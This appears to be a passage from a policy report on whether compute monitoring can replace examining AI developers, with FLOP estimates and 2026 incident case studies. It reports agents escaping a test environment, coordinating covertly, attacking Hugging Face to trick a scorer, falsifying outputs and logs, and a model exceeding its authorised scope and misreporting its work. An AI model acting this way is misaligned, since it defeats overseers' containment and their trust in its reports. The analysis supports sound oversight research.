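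Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that advances in distributed training could weaken rules that assume large, detectable clusters, and says regulators should account for this when designing their rules.

Some of the places are in countries that may not cooperate. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, warn that if only some countries adopt a monitoring scheme, AI work could move to the others. An international inspectorate could take years to set up. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, note that 11 years passed between the first American proposals for international control of nuclear material and the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They doubt that governments have that long for AI.

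For now, the premise holds well for the largest known data centres in countries whose governments are willing to monitor them. That covers much of what a trigger needs. It is a weaker basis for replacing the examination of developers, because the regulator would then have no other way to find a developer it had overlooked.

### What a cloud provider can infer

If regulators can see the compute, most of the information about its use comes from the company that runs the data centre. Heim and colleagues want these companies to act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, as banks do in the fight against money laundering. Each company would keep records, check some of its customers' claims, help secure their models, and in some cases cut off their access to compute.

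The table combines Heim and colleagues' account of what providers can observe with the main limits of each kind of information.

| What the provider can observe | What it can infer | What it still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Who is renting the chips | Whether the details are genuine, or who ultimately controls the customer |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most compute that any one training run could have used | Whether the customer trained one model, trained several or served users |
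| Power use, traffic between machines and to the internet | Whether the work looks like training or inference | What the model is for |
| Activity inside individual chips | A closer estimate of the operations performed | Whether all the operations belonged to the same project |

Providers routinely collect everything in the first three rows, and some collect the fourth. The billing data are the most dependable, because customers can hardly alter the provider's own record of how many chips they rented. Customers can falsify their identity more easily, but so few rent enough chips to train a leading model that a provider could investigate each of them thoroughly.

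A worked example shows how far these records go. A customer rents 40,000 chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). Each has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and the provider assumes 34% utilisation:

40,000 × 10^15 × 0.34 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The customer could therefore have passed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Heim and colleagues say that reaching it would take around 60,000 H100s over the same period and at the same utilisation. Their figure looks too high, because an H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format commonly used for training, and 60,000 of them would reach 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A provider that looked more closely only once a customer rented 60,000 chips could miss a run that the law covers.

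But the total is only an upper limit on any one run. To tell whether the customer trained a single model, the provider can look at how the chips behave. In a large training run, they work steadily, have little contact with the internet, and exchange data with one another in regular patterns. If all 40,000 chips behave like this for three months, the provider can be fairly confident that the customer is training one very large model.

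Heim and colleagues judged that providers could probably recognise large pre-training and inference workloads. The growth of reinforcement learning since then could make this less reliable, because a model that produces huge numbers of answers during training may partly resemble one serving customers.

The classifiers that reached 95% accuracy in published tests also had an easier task than a provider would, because researchers mostly generated the test workloads themselves, on a small number of hardware set-ups. Even 95% accuracy might be too low in practice. Suppose a provider runs 2,000 large jobs a year, of which 20 are training runs that the law covers, and its classifier mislabels 5% of the covered runs and 5% of the other jobs. It would flag 19 of the 20 covered runs and 99 of the other 1,980 jobs, so about five in every six reports to the regulator would be false alarms.

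Heim and colleagues suggest reducing these errors by asking customers to declare what they are doing, comparing the declaration with the classifier's result, and following up where the two conflict or the result is unclear. This is sensible, but it depends on questioning the developer. The more accurate a regulator wants the monitoring to be, the more the regulator has to ask about the work, which replacing examination with monitoring was supposed to avoid.

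### What confidentiality hides

Cloud providers do not normally look at their customers' code or data. Their contracts forbid it unless the law requires access or the provider needs it to keep the machines running, and customers would otherwise be unlikely to trust them with valuable models. A provider therefore cannot see which model a customer is training, what data the model is learning from, or whether the customer has run a given safety test. Heim and colleagues say these details cannot currently be checked without direct access to code or data, and they consider routine access unacceptable.

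Heim and colleagues see a possible way around this in confidential computing. Some recent chips have a protected area that keeps code and data hidden even from the machine's owner, and can produce a signed statement about what ran there. A developer could use this to prove that it ran a certain test and got a certain result, without revealing the model. Nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use when Heim and colleagues wrote. Even if the techniques worked perfectly, someone would have to decide which tests a developer should run and what result is good enough. The regulator would still be examining the developer, though more privately, because it would be looking at test results rather than compute.

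Checks built into chips raise similar problems. Asterisk describes a proposal by Yonadav Shavit, a researcher then at Harvard, in which chips would occasionally save snapshots of a training run. Inspectors could compare these with the plan the developer had registered in advance, using a method that protects the most sensitive details. Bernabei and colleagues would allow chips to check only whether a developer is plausibly training a model for its stated purpose. They would permit collecting snapshots of a model's parameters, or a record that it had passed a compute threshold, but not the training data.

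A snapshot of the parameters discloses the model itself, so whoever holds the snapshots would need strong security and the developers' trust. Bernabei and colleagues regard the choice of verifier as an open question. They also expect legal resistance. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple help it unlock an iPhone in the San Bernardino case, and Apple objected that this would endanger its customers' privacy. The FBI found another way into the phone before a court settled the matter, so the case left open how far a government can compel a company to give such help.

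Counting a company's chips is much less intrusive than examining its research, but finding out what the chips are doing is only somewhat less intrusive. Regulators can't yet have monitoring that is both very private and very informative, because the techniques that might eventually allow it are unfinished.

### Whether that is enough

Suppose all of this works, and the provider correctly reports that a named company has trained one model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The regulator must then decide whether the result is acceptable. If the law allows runs of that size, the decision depends on what the model can do and how the company tests, secures and uses it, and compute data do not reveal failures in any of these.

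Better chips and classifiers would improve knowledge of what is running and at what scale, but they would not provide a standard for which large models are safe enough or show whether a developer has met it.

The final premise is much easier to defend when the law permits no large runs at all.

### Caps and bans

A cap forbids training a model with more than a set amount of compute. An observer only needs to establish whether a run exceeded the cap. Nobody has to assess the developer's tests or security, because they don't affect whether the run was lawful. Legislators made a single judgement about risk for all developers when they set the cap.

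This makes a cap well suited to compute monitoring, but it also prohibits companies from training larger models that they could have trained safely. Legislators also have to be confident that everything below the cap is acceptable, since nobody will examine it. They will become less confident as training methods improve, unless they keep lowering the cap or restrict the research behind the improvements.

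Barnett and colleagues compare five plans that would halt or restrict dangerous AI development. Of these, a moratorium on making new AI chips would require the least inspection. Governments would only have to confirm that factories had stopped producing advanced chips, which rival states could check for themselves, and would not need to identify what existing chips are doing. Barnett and colleagues think a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips or on research, if governments acted soon enough.

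Timing is a serious difficulty for a moratorium. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 16 million H100 equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. At the speed and utilisation assumed in the cloud example, training a model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 38,000 of them, so the existing stock could support more than 400 such runs at once if it were used for nothing else. A moratorium beginning now would limit how much larger AI projects could become, but it would not prevent many more runs of a size that legislators already consider worth regulating. Those runs would still need a cap or an examination.

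Barnett and colleagues' other new plan is for a world where leaders act only after AI has done substantial harm. After an emergency response, governments would set strict limits on training compute and monitor chips worldwide. They could shut the chips off completely or permit some verified workloads. A complete shutdown would require very little judgement about developers, but society would lose the benefits of running AI. Permitting some workloads would keep part of those benefits, but someone would have to decide which work is safe.

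The same paper lists many measures that do not involve compute. Developers would report their models' capabilities, outsiders would evaluate the models, inspectors would look at safety and security practices, auditors would work inside the companies, and employees would have protected ways to report dangers. Barnett and colleagues rate outside evaluations and whistleblower channels as technically ready, and inspections and in-house auditors as needing significant work. They give limits enforced by the chips themselves their lowest rating, which is for measures that lack working prototypes. The ratings are preliminary and concern whether a measure can be put into practice, not how well it would work. Still, they count against the idea that hardware offers a simpler substitute for dealing with developers.

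A cap avoids the question of whether larger models are safe, but even a complete halt would eventually raise it. Barnett and colleagues want a halt to be reversible once safety is assured. Compute records could show that everyone had obeyed the halt, but not that larger models had become safe to train. Before lifting it, governments would need evidence about the models and the people proposing to build them.

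### Chips that run only with a licence

Some proposals would have the hardware enforce the rules. A chip could be built to check for a digital permit signed by a regulator, and to slow down or stop when the permit expired. A developer could own the chips but would need a permit to use them for a large training run. If such chips worked as intended, a regulator could stop an unlawful run without waiting for a court or relying on the developer to obey.

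Part of this is possible without new chips. Cloud providers control their machines and can already close a customer's account. Heim and colleagues propose that providers withhold large amounts of compute until a developer proves that it has notified the government or obtained any approval the law requires. Blocking a particular model is harder because the provider would first have to recognise it, and providers normally cannot see a customer's code or data.

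In either version, the permit records a decision somebody has already made. Suppose two companies each apply to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP on identical chips. The first has tested its previous models thoroughly and guards them well, while the second has done neither. A chip can verify the regulator's signature, but it cannot compare the two applications. An official has to decide what evidence each company must provide, whether that evidence is good enough, and what would justify withdrawing the permit later. If the official approves the careless company by mistake, the chips will run its model without any sign that something is wrong.

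One kind of permit needs no such decision. The law could grant a permit automatically for every run below a fixed amount of compute and for none above it. But that is a cap enforced by the chip, with all of a cap's drawbacks. A regulator that wants to allow some large runs and refuse others has to examine the applicants. Heim and colleagues accept this when they suggest that approval to release a highly capable model could depend on an evaluation done to a specified standard.

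### Who holds the replacement view

Where large training runs remain legal, none of these authors argues for replacing the examination of developers with compute monitoring. Heim and colleagues, who give the most detailed account of what cloud providers could do, say their scheme is meant to complement existing rules on developers, not replace them. Bernabei and colleagues call compute-based enforcement a "prominent component" of regulation, which leaves room for others.

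Asterisk's article puts the most emphasis on chips, but it also calls compute governance "only as good as the standards it enforces". Under its proposal, developers would have to register large training runs in advance and report their safety measures, the results of tests on their previous model and the tests planned for the new one. The article acknowledges that methods for evaluating advanced models were still at an early stage. That was a reason to improve the tests, and the article does not suggest that chip records could replace them.

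A proposal by Jason Matheny, chief executive of the research organisation RAND, comes closer to replacement. An article by the United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Sydney, quotes him as saying that cloud providers could screen their customers and also "know your process", meaning the algorithm that a customer runs. The article suggests that providers assess whether a process is likely to produce a medicine or to train a cyberweapon. This would move much of the scrutiny from the developer to the provider. But a provider could seldom make that assessment from chip numbers and traffic. It would usually have to look at the code and data, which means examining the developer's work, so the proposal mostly changes who does the examining.

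People who favour caps and bans come closest to the strict view, because they would rely on compute to stop large training runs whatever the developer's practices, but most of them add other controls. As Barnett and colleagues summarise it, *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan to prevent superintelligence for two decades, combines compute thresholds with licences and requires developers to justify the safety of their systems. *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 proposal, relies more on limits enforced by hardware, but it also increases developers' legal liability for systems that are autonomous, general and highly intelligent. The moratorium on chip production fits the strict view best, since it could operate without anyone visiting an AI company, but it is meant to stop AI projects from growing, not to supervise the ones that continue.

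## What compute records cannot show about safety practices

Outside estimates of developers' compute are still rough, but suppose a regulator knew where every AI chip was, who was using it at any moment, and how many operations went into each model. This exaggerates a real possibility, since a UN (2025) document lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders can verify now or in the near future. The regulator would never miss a large training run, but it would know very little about how the developer tested the model, guarded it or used it.

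### Two developers with the same record

Two companies with very different safety practices could have training records that match in every entry. Suppose each trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP on 40,000 identical chips over the same 90 days, using the same data and methods, so that the finished models are also the same. The first company spends months on tests, finds that its model sometimes ignores the limits in its instructions, and delays the release to correct this. It encrypts the parameters, gives few employees access to them, and monitors what the model does when staff use it. The second company runs a handful of tests and misses the fault. It keeps the parameters on a server from which hundreds of employees could copy them, and lets the model work unsupervised on the company's own software.

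Safety work uses compute too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), for instance, says that the company is using significantly more compute for monitors that read its models' reasoning. If the second company's chips had done nothing between the end of training and the release, the regulator could conclude that nobody had tested the finished model. But if both companies ran tests, the records wouldn't show what the tests were for. If the first company used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to look for dangerous behaviour, and the second used the same amount to measure its model's coding skill for an advertisement, the totals would match again. The regulator would have to read the tests to tell the companies apart.

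After its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model tries to compromise the computers around it. It found that adding the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. These additions change neither the model's parameters nor the compute used to train it. OpenAI designed the test itself after the incident, but even a much smaller reduction would mean that the same training record is compatible with very different levels of danger.

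Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some model work in August over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were strong enough for it to continue. With perfect compute records, a regulator could check whether OpenAI had slowed down and Anthropic had not, but it could not tell whether OpenAI was more careful or had more to fix, or whether Anthropic's confidence was justified.

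### What the regulator would still have to find out

| Question | Evidence that would settle it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What did the tests find, and were they adequate? | Full results, the design of the tests, the time and access the testers had | The developer, and outside evaluators for their own tests |
| Does the model deceive people or exceed its instructions? | Transcripts of long tasks, set against what the model was told to do | The developer, and evaluators with access to the model |
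| Does containment hold during training and testing? | Network settings, attempts to break out, records of outside connections | The developer, its testing partners and its cloud provider |
| Are the parameters and research secrets safe? | Lists of who has access, records of copying, results of simulated thefts | The developer's security staff and its cloud provider |
| Could an insider do serious damage? | Vetting records, limits on what one person can change, reports from colleagues | The developer's security and personnel staff, and its employees |
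| How does the company use the model before release? | The model's tasks and permissions, the coverage of monitoring, past alerts | The developer |
| Who can stop a run or a release? | Written authority, minutes of decisions, what happened after earlier warnings | Managers, the board and the staff on duty |

Developers can easily hand over test results, but the results are hard to judge. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of the model's misbehaviour leading to catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its confidence also rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. METR's *Updated Review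 of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a different Anthropic report, says that the reviewers got answers to more than two dozen questions and that the report relies substantially on private evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring.

A model's tendencies are harder to establish because it may behave differently when it detects a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises. The model completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs it continued after testers had told it explicitly that anything not listed was off limits. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and cautioned that the model might have suspected a simulation. To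 interpret the 29.2% figure, a regulator would need the instructions, the transcripts and some idea of how realistic the exercises looked.

Containment means keeping a model under test away from systems it is not supposed to reach. A developer can mistakenly believe that its containment works, so the regulator needs the results of attempts to break it as well as a written description. Some of that evidence may belong to a testing partner that the regulator does not supervise.

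Stealing a model leaves hardly any trace in compute records, because copying a file of parameters takes almost no computing. The thief's later use of the model might appear in chip records, but those records would not show that the model was stolen. OpenAI lists encryption of checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, among its protections for Astra. To check that protection, an official would have to find out who holds the decryption keys.

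Compute records are also poor at revealing leaked research secrets or sabotage by insiders, two of the company-level risks that Ball and Ramakrishnan stress. A valuable training method can fit in a short document or an engineer's memory, so even complete compute records would miss some leaks. AI agents now raise a similar concern. During the July break-in, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets stored in the company's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Developers therefore have to ask which systems each model can reach and who would notice if it went further, as they already do for employees.

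Chip records could show how much compute a company uses internally, but not what it allows its models to do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock and Mehta, 2026) proposes categories of information for developers to publish or report privately to regulators. Reports alone may not reveal weaknesses that the company hasn't noticed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Chip records from the week before would presumably not have revealed them, because the monitoring system would have appeared to be running normally.

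A perfect compute record would show to the minute when a training run stopped, but not how long the company had known something was wrong. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. To find out what happened in between, a regulator would need to see the alert log and talk to the people who were on duty.

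Compute records are more useful for confirming a pause. OpenAI held back a large reinforcement learning run until 28 August, when it had put new safety and security requirements in place. With a perfect count of compute, officials could verify that the run had not started before that date, but not that the requirements were adequate or that the company had met them. A decision to stop a release is harder to detect because the company moves the chips to other work.

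### The break-in at Hugging Face

Three cases from 2026 can help test these claims by considering what a regulator would have learned in each from chip counts, workload labels such as "training" or "evaluation", and detailed logs of what the models did. The companies and their reviewers did not address this question, so the answers are inferences from their accounts.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Most of the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. They found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated at OpenAI's request. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this message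 board and 700 joined the attack.

The main source of the activity was an internal research model that OpenAI calls "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol. Greenblatt attributes only about 5% of the activity to Sol itself. This is not a controlled comparison, because OpenAI may have run fewer Sol agents or given them less time to reason. Still, a regulator that ranked the two models by size would have had little reason to worry about one more than the other.

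OpenAI had several warnings. An internal team saw the message board and some unauthorised internet access in late May. Axios reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff traced it to the agents but decided the evaluation could continue. On 4 July the agents overloaded a shared software service, causing it to fail. The security team rebuilt the service and the tests resumed, because the people leading the response did not know what the earlier team had seen. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

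Chip counts would probably have revealed none of this, since OpenAI was using its own computing capacity for permitted work. A label would have read "cybersecurity evaluation", which was correct. The service failure on 4 July was the closest thing to a compute signal, and OpenAI's own staff noticed it but did not understand what it meant.

A record of compute for each task might have been more informative. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the main evaluation, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents behind the incident also used an unusually large amount of reasoning. An observer might have noticed high compute use on these unsolved tasks. But the pattern could look much the same whether an agent was thinking hard about its task or breaking into another company.

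Detailed logs would have revealed the break-in if someone had read them. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. It made this estimate in hindsight, after using what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

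### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar problems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, starting in April, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner that supplied the test environment.

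The three models behaved differently. The oldest continued its attacks after recognising in its reasoning that the target was real. The second considered that it might be on the real internet but wrongly concluded that it was not. The newest stopped once it had evidence that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic warns that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

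These were six of 141,006 runs, and nothing suggests that they used an unusual amount of compute, so a chip count would not have helped. The workload label would again have been accurate. Records of network connections could have exposed the problem in April, because they would have shown traffic between the internet and machines that both companies believed were cut off from it. Anthropic accepts that it and its partner could have reviewed their transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

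In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the degree to which a model acts as its developers intend. It later withdrew that view and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. Closing the open connection is enough if that was the only fault, but a reckless model could cause trouble elsewhere. Neither chip counts nor labels would help a regulator choose between the two explanations.

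The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the larger follow-up search, which found four incidents in total, all in evaluations built by the same partner. A regulator that examined only the developer's buildings and machines could have missed this common cause.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and describing its work to users. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint also reports that OpenAI had made progress against "model laziness", in which a model makes less effort when a task gets difficult, but had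 to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

A regulator with chip counts could have learned how large the training run was, and labels would have separated training from testing. It might later have noticed that no customers were using the model, but it could not have told whether this was because OpenAI had a safety concern, too few chips or a new marketing plan. Transcripts of the tests would have revealed the unauthorised actions to a reader who knew what the user had authorised.

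OpenAI intends to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and to correct the deceptive behaviour through reinforcement learning, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. If one of those versions passes the tests, it will have the same base model as the version that failed, built with the same compute. Compute records could show a regulator that OpenAI had done more training, but only new tests would show whether that training had corrected the behaviour.

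The public account of GPT-6.1 relies on OpenAI's statements. AISI's results are for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, but with safeguards that AISI's tests had left out. A regulator would want to know why Astra met the company's standard and GPT-6.1 did not, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence. Compute played no evident part in that decision, or in OpenAI's response to internal evaluations of Astra in August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security rules.

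### What detailed logs can do

Two of these cases also support a much more favourable view of monitoring, if it includes detailed workload logs. Anthropic identified all three of its July incidents within a day of starting its review, although the earliest was about three months old. In the OpenAI case, the investigators received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Unlike records of power use or chip-hours, these transcripts allowed Greenblatt and his colleagues to work out that the agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

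The logs left important questions open. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, whether training had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned remedies would work. Compute records could help identify the models by showing what ran and when. To answer the other questions, investigators need access to the developer's staff and systems, and at OpenAI that access was limited. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly examine data from the infrastructure, and their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also did not publish the prompt it gave the agents.

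Logs can also be wrong. More than 7% of the transcripts in the investigators' data contained outputs that agents had deliberately falsified, though Greenblatt describes the examples the investigators saw as tests that were easy to notice. Agents also altered some other activity logs, but the investigators found no successful change to the source of the transcripts. A cloud provider's separate record would be a useful check if the agents could not reach it. That isn't guaranteed, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's own cloud infrastructure.

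Even an accurate log is useful only if its reviewer can spot problems. OpenAI found monitors that read a model's reasoning very effective when it applied them to the July records. But one of Anthropic's monitors flagged 1% of actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not, according to noze. This suggests that the model's justifications misled the monitor. A regulator that knew only that a company had monitoring would not know whether the monitoring worked.

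### When logging becomes developer oversight

Records of chips, hours and operations describe machines. A log that also includes a model's messages, its reasoning or the outside systems it contacted shows how the developer runs its models. Interpreting that log requires knowing the developer's rules. OpenAI lets some agents communicate and gave its test machines a limited way to download software, so the same message or connection could be permitted in one evaluation and a serious breach in another. An official who asks what the company had authorised, and whether anyone responded to an alert, is overseeing the developer, even if the law calls the work compute monitoring.

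The same equipment could be used to monitor compute and to check safety practices. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a scheme in which a company stores evidence of its workloads, and a verifier can later demand that it submit a random part of that evidence to a secure environment. The environment then releases only an answer, in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand. That answer could be the number of operations, for monitoring compute, or whether any agent left its test environment, for checking the developer's containment. For the containment check, somebody also has to decide what counts as leaving and what the company must do if an agent leaves.

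## Licences, safety cases and audits: examining a developer once it is identified

Once a regulator has identified a developer, someone has to set the standard for its practices, gather evidence about them, and decide what happens if they fall short. Licences, safety cases and audits divide this work differently. With a licence, an official decides whether the developer may go ahead. In a safety case, the developer explains in writing why going ahead is safe enough. In an audit, someone else checks what the developer has written or done. A law can combine them, for instance by requiring an auditor to check the safety case before an official grants a licence.

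### Licences tied to a compute line

Anderljung and co-authors made an early case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They proposed safety standards for the most capable models, registration and reporting so that officials would know who was building these models, and enforcement powers that could include licences. The standards would cover risk assessment before release, outside scrutiny of the model, and monitoring after release.

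In September 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework in which an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. They gave GPT-4 as an example but did not set a compute threshold. A licensed company would have to manage its risks, test models before release and report incidents, and the licensing body could audit applicants. The senators' Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer above it could not release a model without taking part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. This requirement is weaker than a licence because the bill did not set a standard for passing the tests.

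*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is more detailed. The law would cover a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. Unlike the state laws, it would apply in full to a new laboratory with rich investors and no revenue. The regulator would have to review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

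Each covered developer would file a safety framework covering five kinds of risk: biological, nuclear and similar weapons, hacking, the automation of AI research, large-scale manipulation, and models acting outside human control. For each risk, it would explain how it tests for it and why those tests are sufficient, what results would oblige it to respond, and when it would notify the government. Government examiners would then judge whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. ARI would let the government delegate the judgement about compliance to private firms, but the government would have to judge the framework's adequacy itself.

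This isn't strictly a licence either, because a developer could begin training without a permit. But if the developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work on the model would stop until they settled the dispute. Senior officials could also order an immediate halt in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

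The federal review process is already something like a licence for developers, and its criteria are secret. According to ARI, the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of advanced models. A statute would at least let developers challenge a refusal in court.

OpenAI has proposed a different trigger. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. They would define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts how a text continues, together with other evaluations. To cross the first threshold, a developer would mostly have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing.

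Perplexity is closely related to loss, so it is a more direct measure of capability than compute. But it is much harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, and nobody else can verify them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and that they miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. A regulator could use compute to find the developers that should report their perplexity, but it would have to run the measurements itself before basing permission on them.

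Legislators also have to choose when a developer needs permission. A licence to release a model can be based on tests of the finished model, but it would come too late for dangers that arise inside the company. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during testing, before any release decision. A licence to train would come early enough, but the regulator could then examine only the developer's plans, its security and its record with earlier models. A regulator worried about dangers both before and after release would need to make at least two decisions for each model.

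### Entrenched incumbents and weak regulators

Critics of licensing argue that it protects the largest companies from competition. Preparing an application costs about the same for large and small developers. A $10 million application would use 0.2% of the budget of a developer that spends $5 billion a year, but 10% of the budget of one that spends $100 million. Large companies also employ many of the people who understand the technology best, so they are likely to advise officials on the standards and may recommend what they already do.

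ARI replies that its plan would reach only a handful of rich developers and that companies could contribute to the standards but not write them. The plan would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. These limits protect startups well, but they do less for a challenger just above the threshold. Under the blueprint, the regulator can raise its requirements when one company demonstrates a stronger safeguard, and later standards can never reduce the public's margin of safety. That is good for safety, but it also gives a market leader a way to raise its rivals' costs by adopting expensive measures first.

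The other common objection is that officials will not be competent or independent enough to judge applications. An official who cannot tell good evidence from bad may approve every application or delay harmless models for months. A careless approval could be worse than none, because the public might trust a model that nobody had examined properly.

ARI proposes giving the examiners their own funding and letting them hire at the pay rates of a national laboratory. Some would test models, while a standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks would examine how each company works. A developer could still be sued after a favourable examination. These measures would help, but Congress would have to pay for them every year, and the government would compete for staff with the companies it examines.

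Without a binding standard, however, each company decides for itself when to stop, and loses ground if its competitors continue. InfoCom reports OpenAI's complaint that it paused training at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A common rule would reduce that disadvantage for careful developers. The problem OpenAI describes is real, although the company also has an interest in seeing its competitors regulated.

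The objection about weak regulators is the harder one to answer, because a narrow threshold can spare most small companies but cannot give regulators expertise. Regulators' weakness is a reason to start with examinations and a power to stop dangerous work, rather than with a permit for every training run. Harmless projects can then continue even if an examiner is slow, but dangerous work can also begin before anyone has looked at it.

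### What a safety case contains

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries in which failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI developers, who should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, meaning that the systems do not pose an unacceptable risk.

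A safety case has a main claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. The argument usually divides the main claim into smaller ones that somebody can check. The argument matters as much as the evidence, because good test results prove little if the tests concern a different model or danger.

Suppose a developer wants to continue a reinforcement learning run for another 30 days on an isolated cluster of 20,000 chips. Its main claim is that the run is very unlikely to lead to an intrusion into anyone else's computers. A safety case for this claim might have three parts.

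| Sub-claim | Evidence | Use of compute data |
|---|---|---|
| The run will add no more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount for which the safety tests remain valid | Number of chips, hours of use, measured utilisation | Can support the claim directly |
| Agents cannot get out of the test environment | Deliberate attempts to escape, network settings | Almost none |
| If an agent does get out, staff will stop it before it does harm | Tests of the monitoring system, response times in drills | Can confirm when the chips stopped |

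The first sub-claim is there because the developer tested the model as it was at the start of the 30 days. More training could make the model better at escaping, so the results are valid only up to a limit. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and the run lasts about 2.6 million seconds. At 30% utilisation the calculation is:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 2.6 million ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

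This is below the limit, although at 40% utilisation the run would slightly exceed it. An outsider with the chip records could check the claim and warn the developer when the safety case was about to expire. But the outsider could not tell from the records whether 2 × 10^25 was the right limit. The right limit depends on how quickly the model's abilities grow with training, which the developer has to find out by testing.

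For the second sub-claim, suppose that the developer has made 300 attempts to break out of the environment, and all have failed. Under a standard statistical rule, if none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, which here is 1%. At that rate, if the agents make 1,000 attempts of their own during the run, about 10 would succeed.

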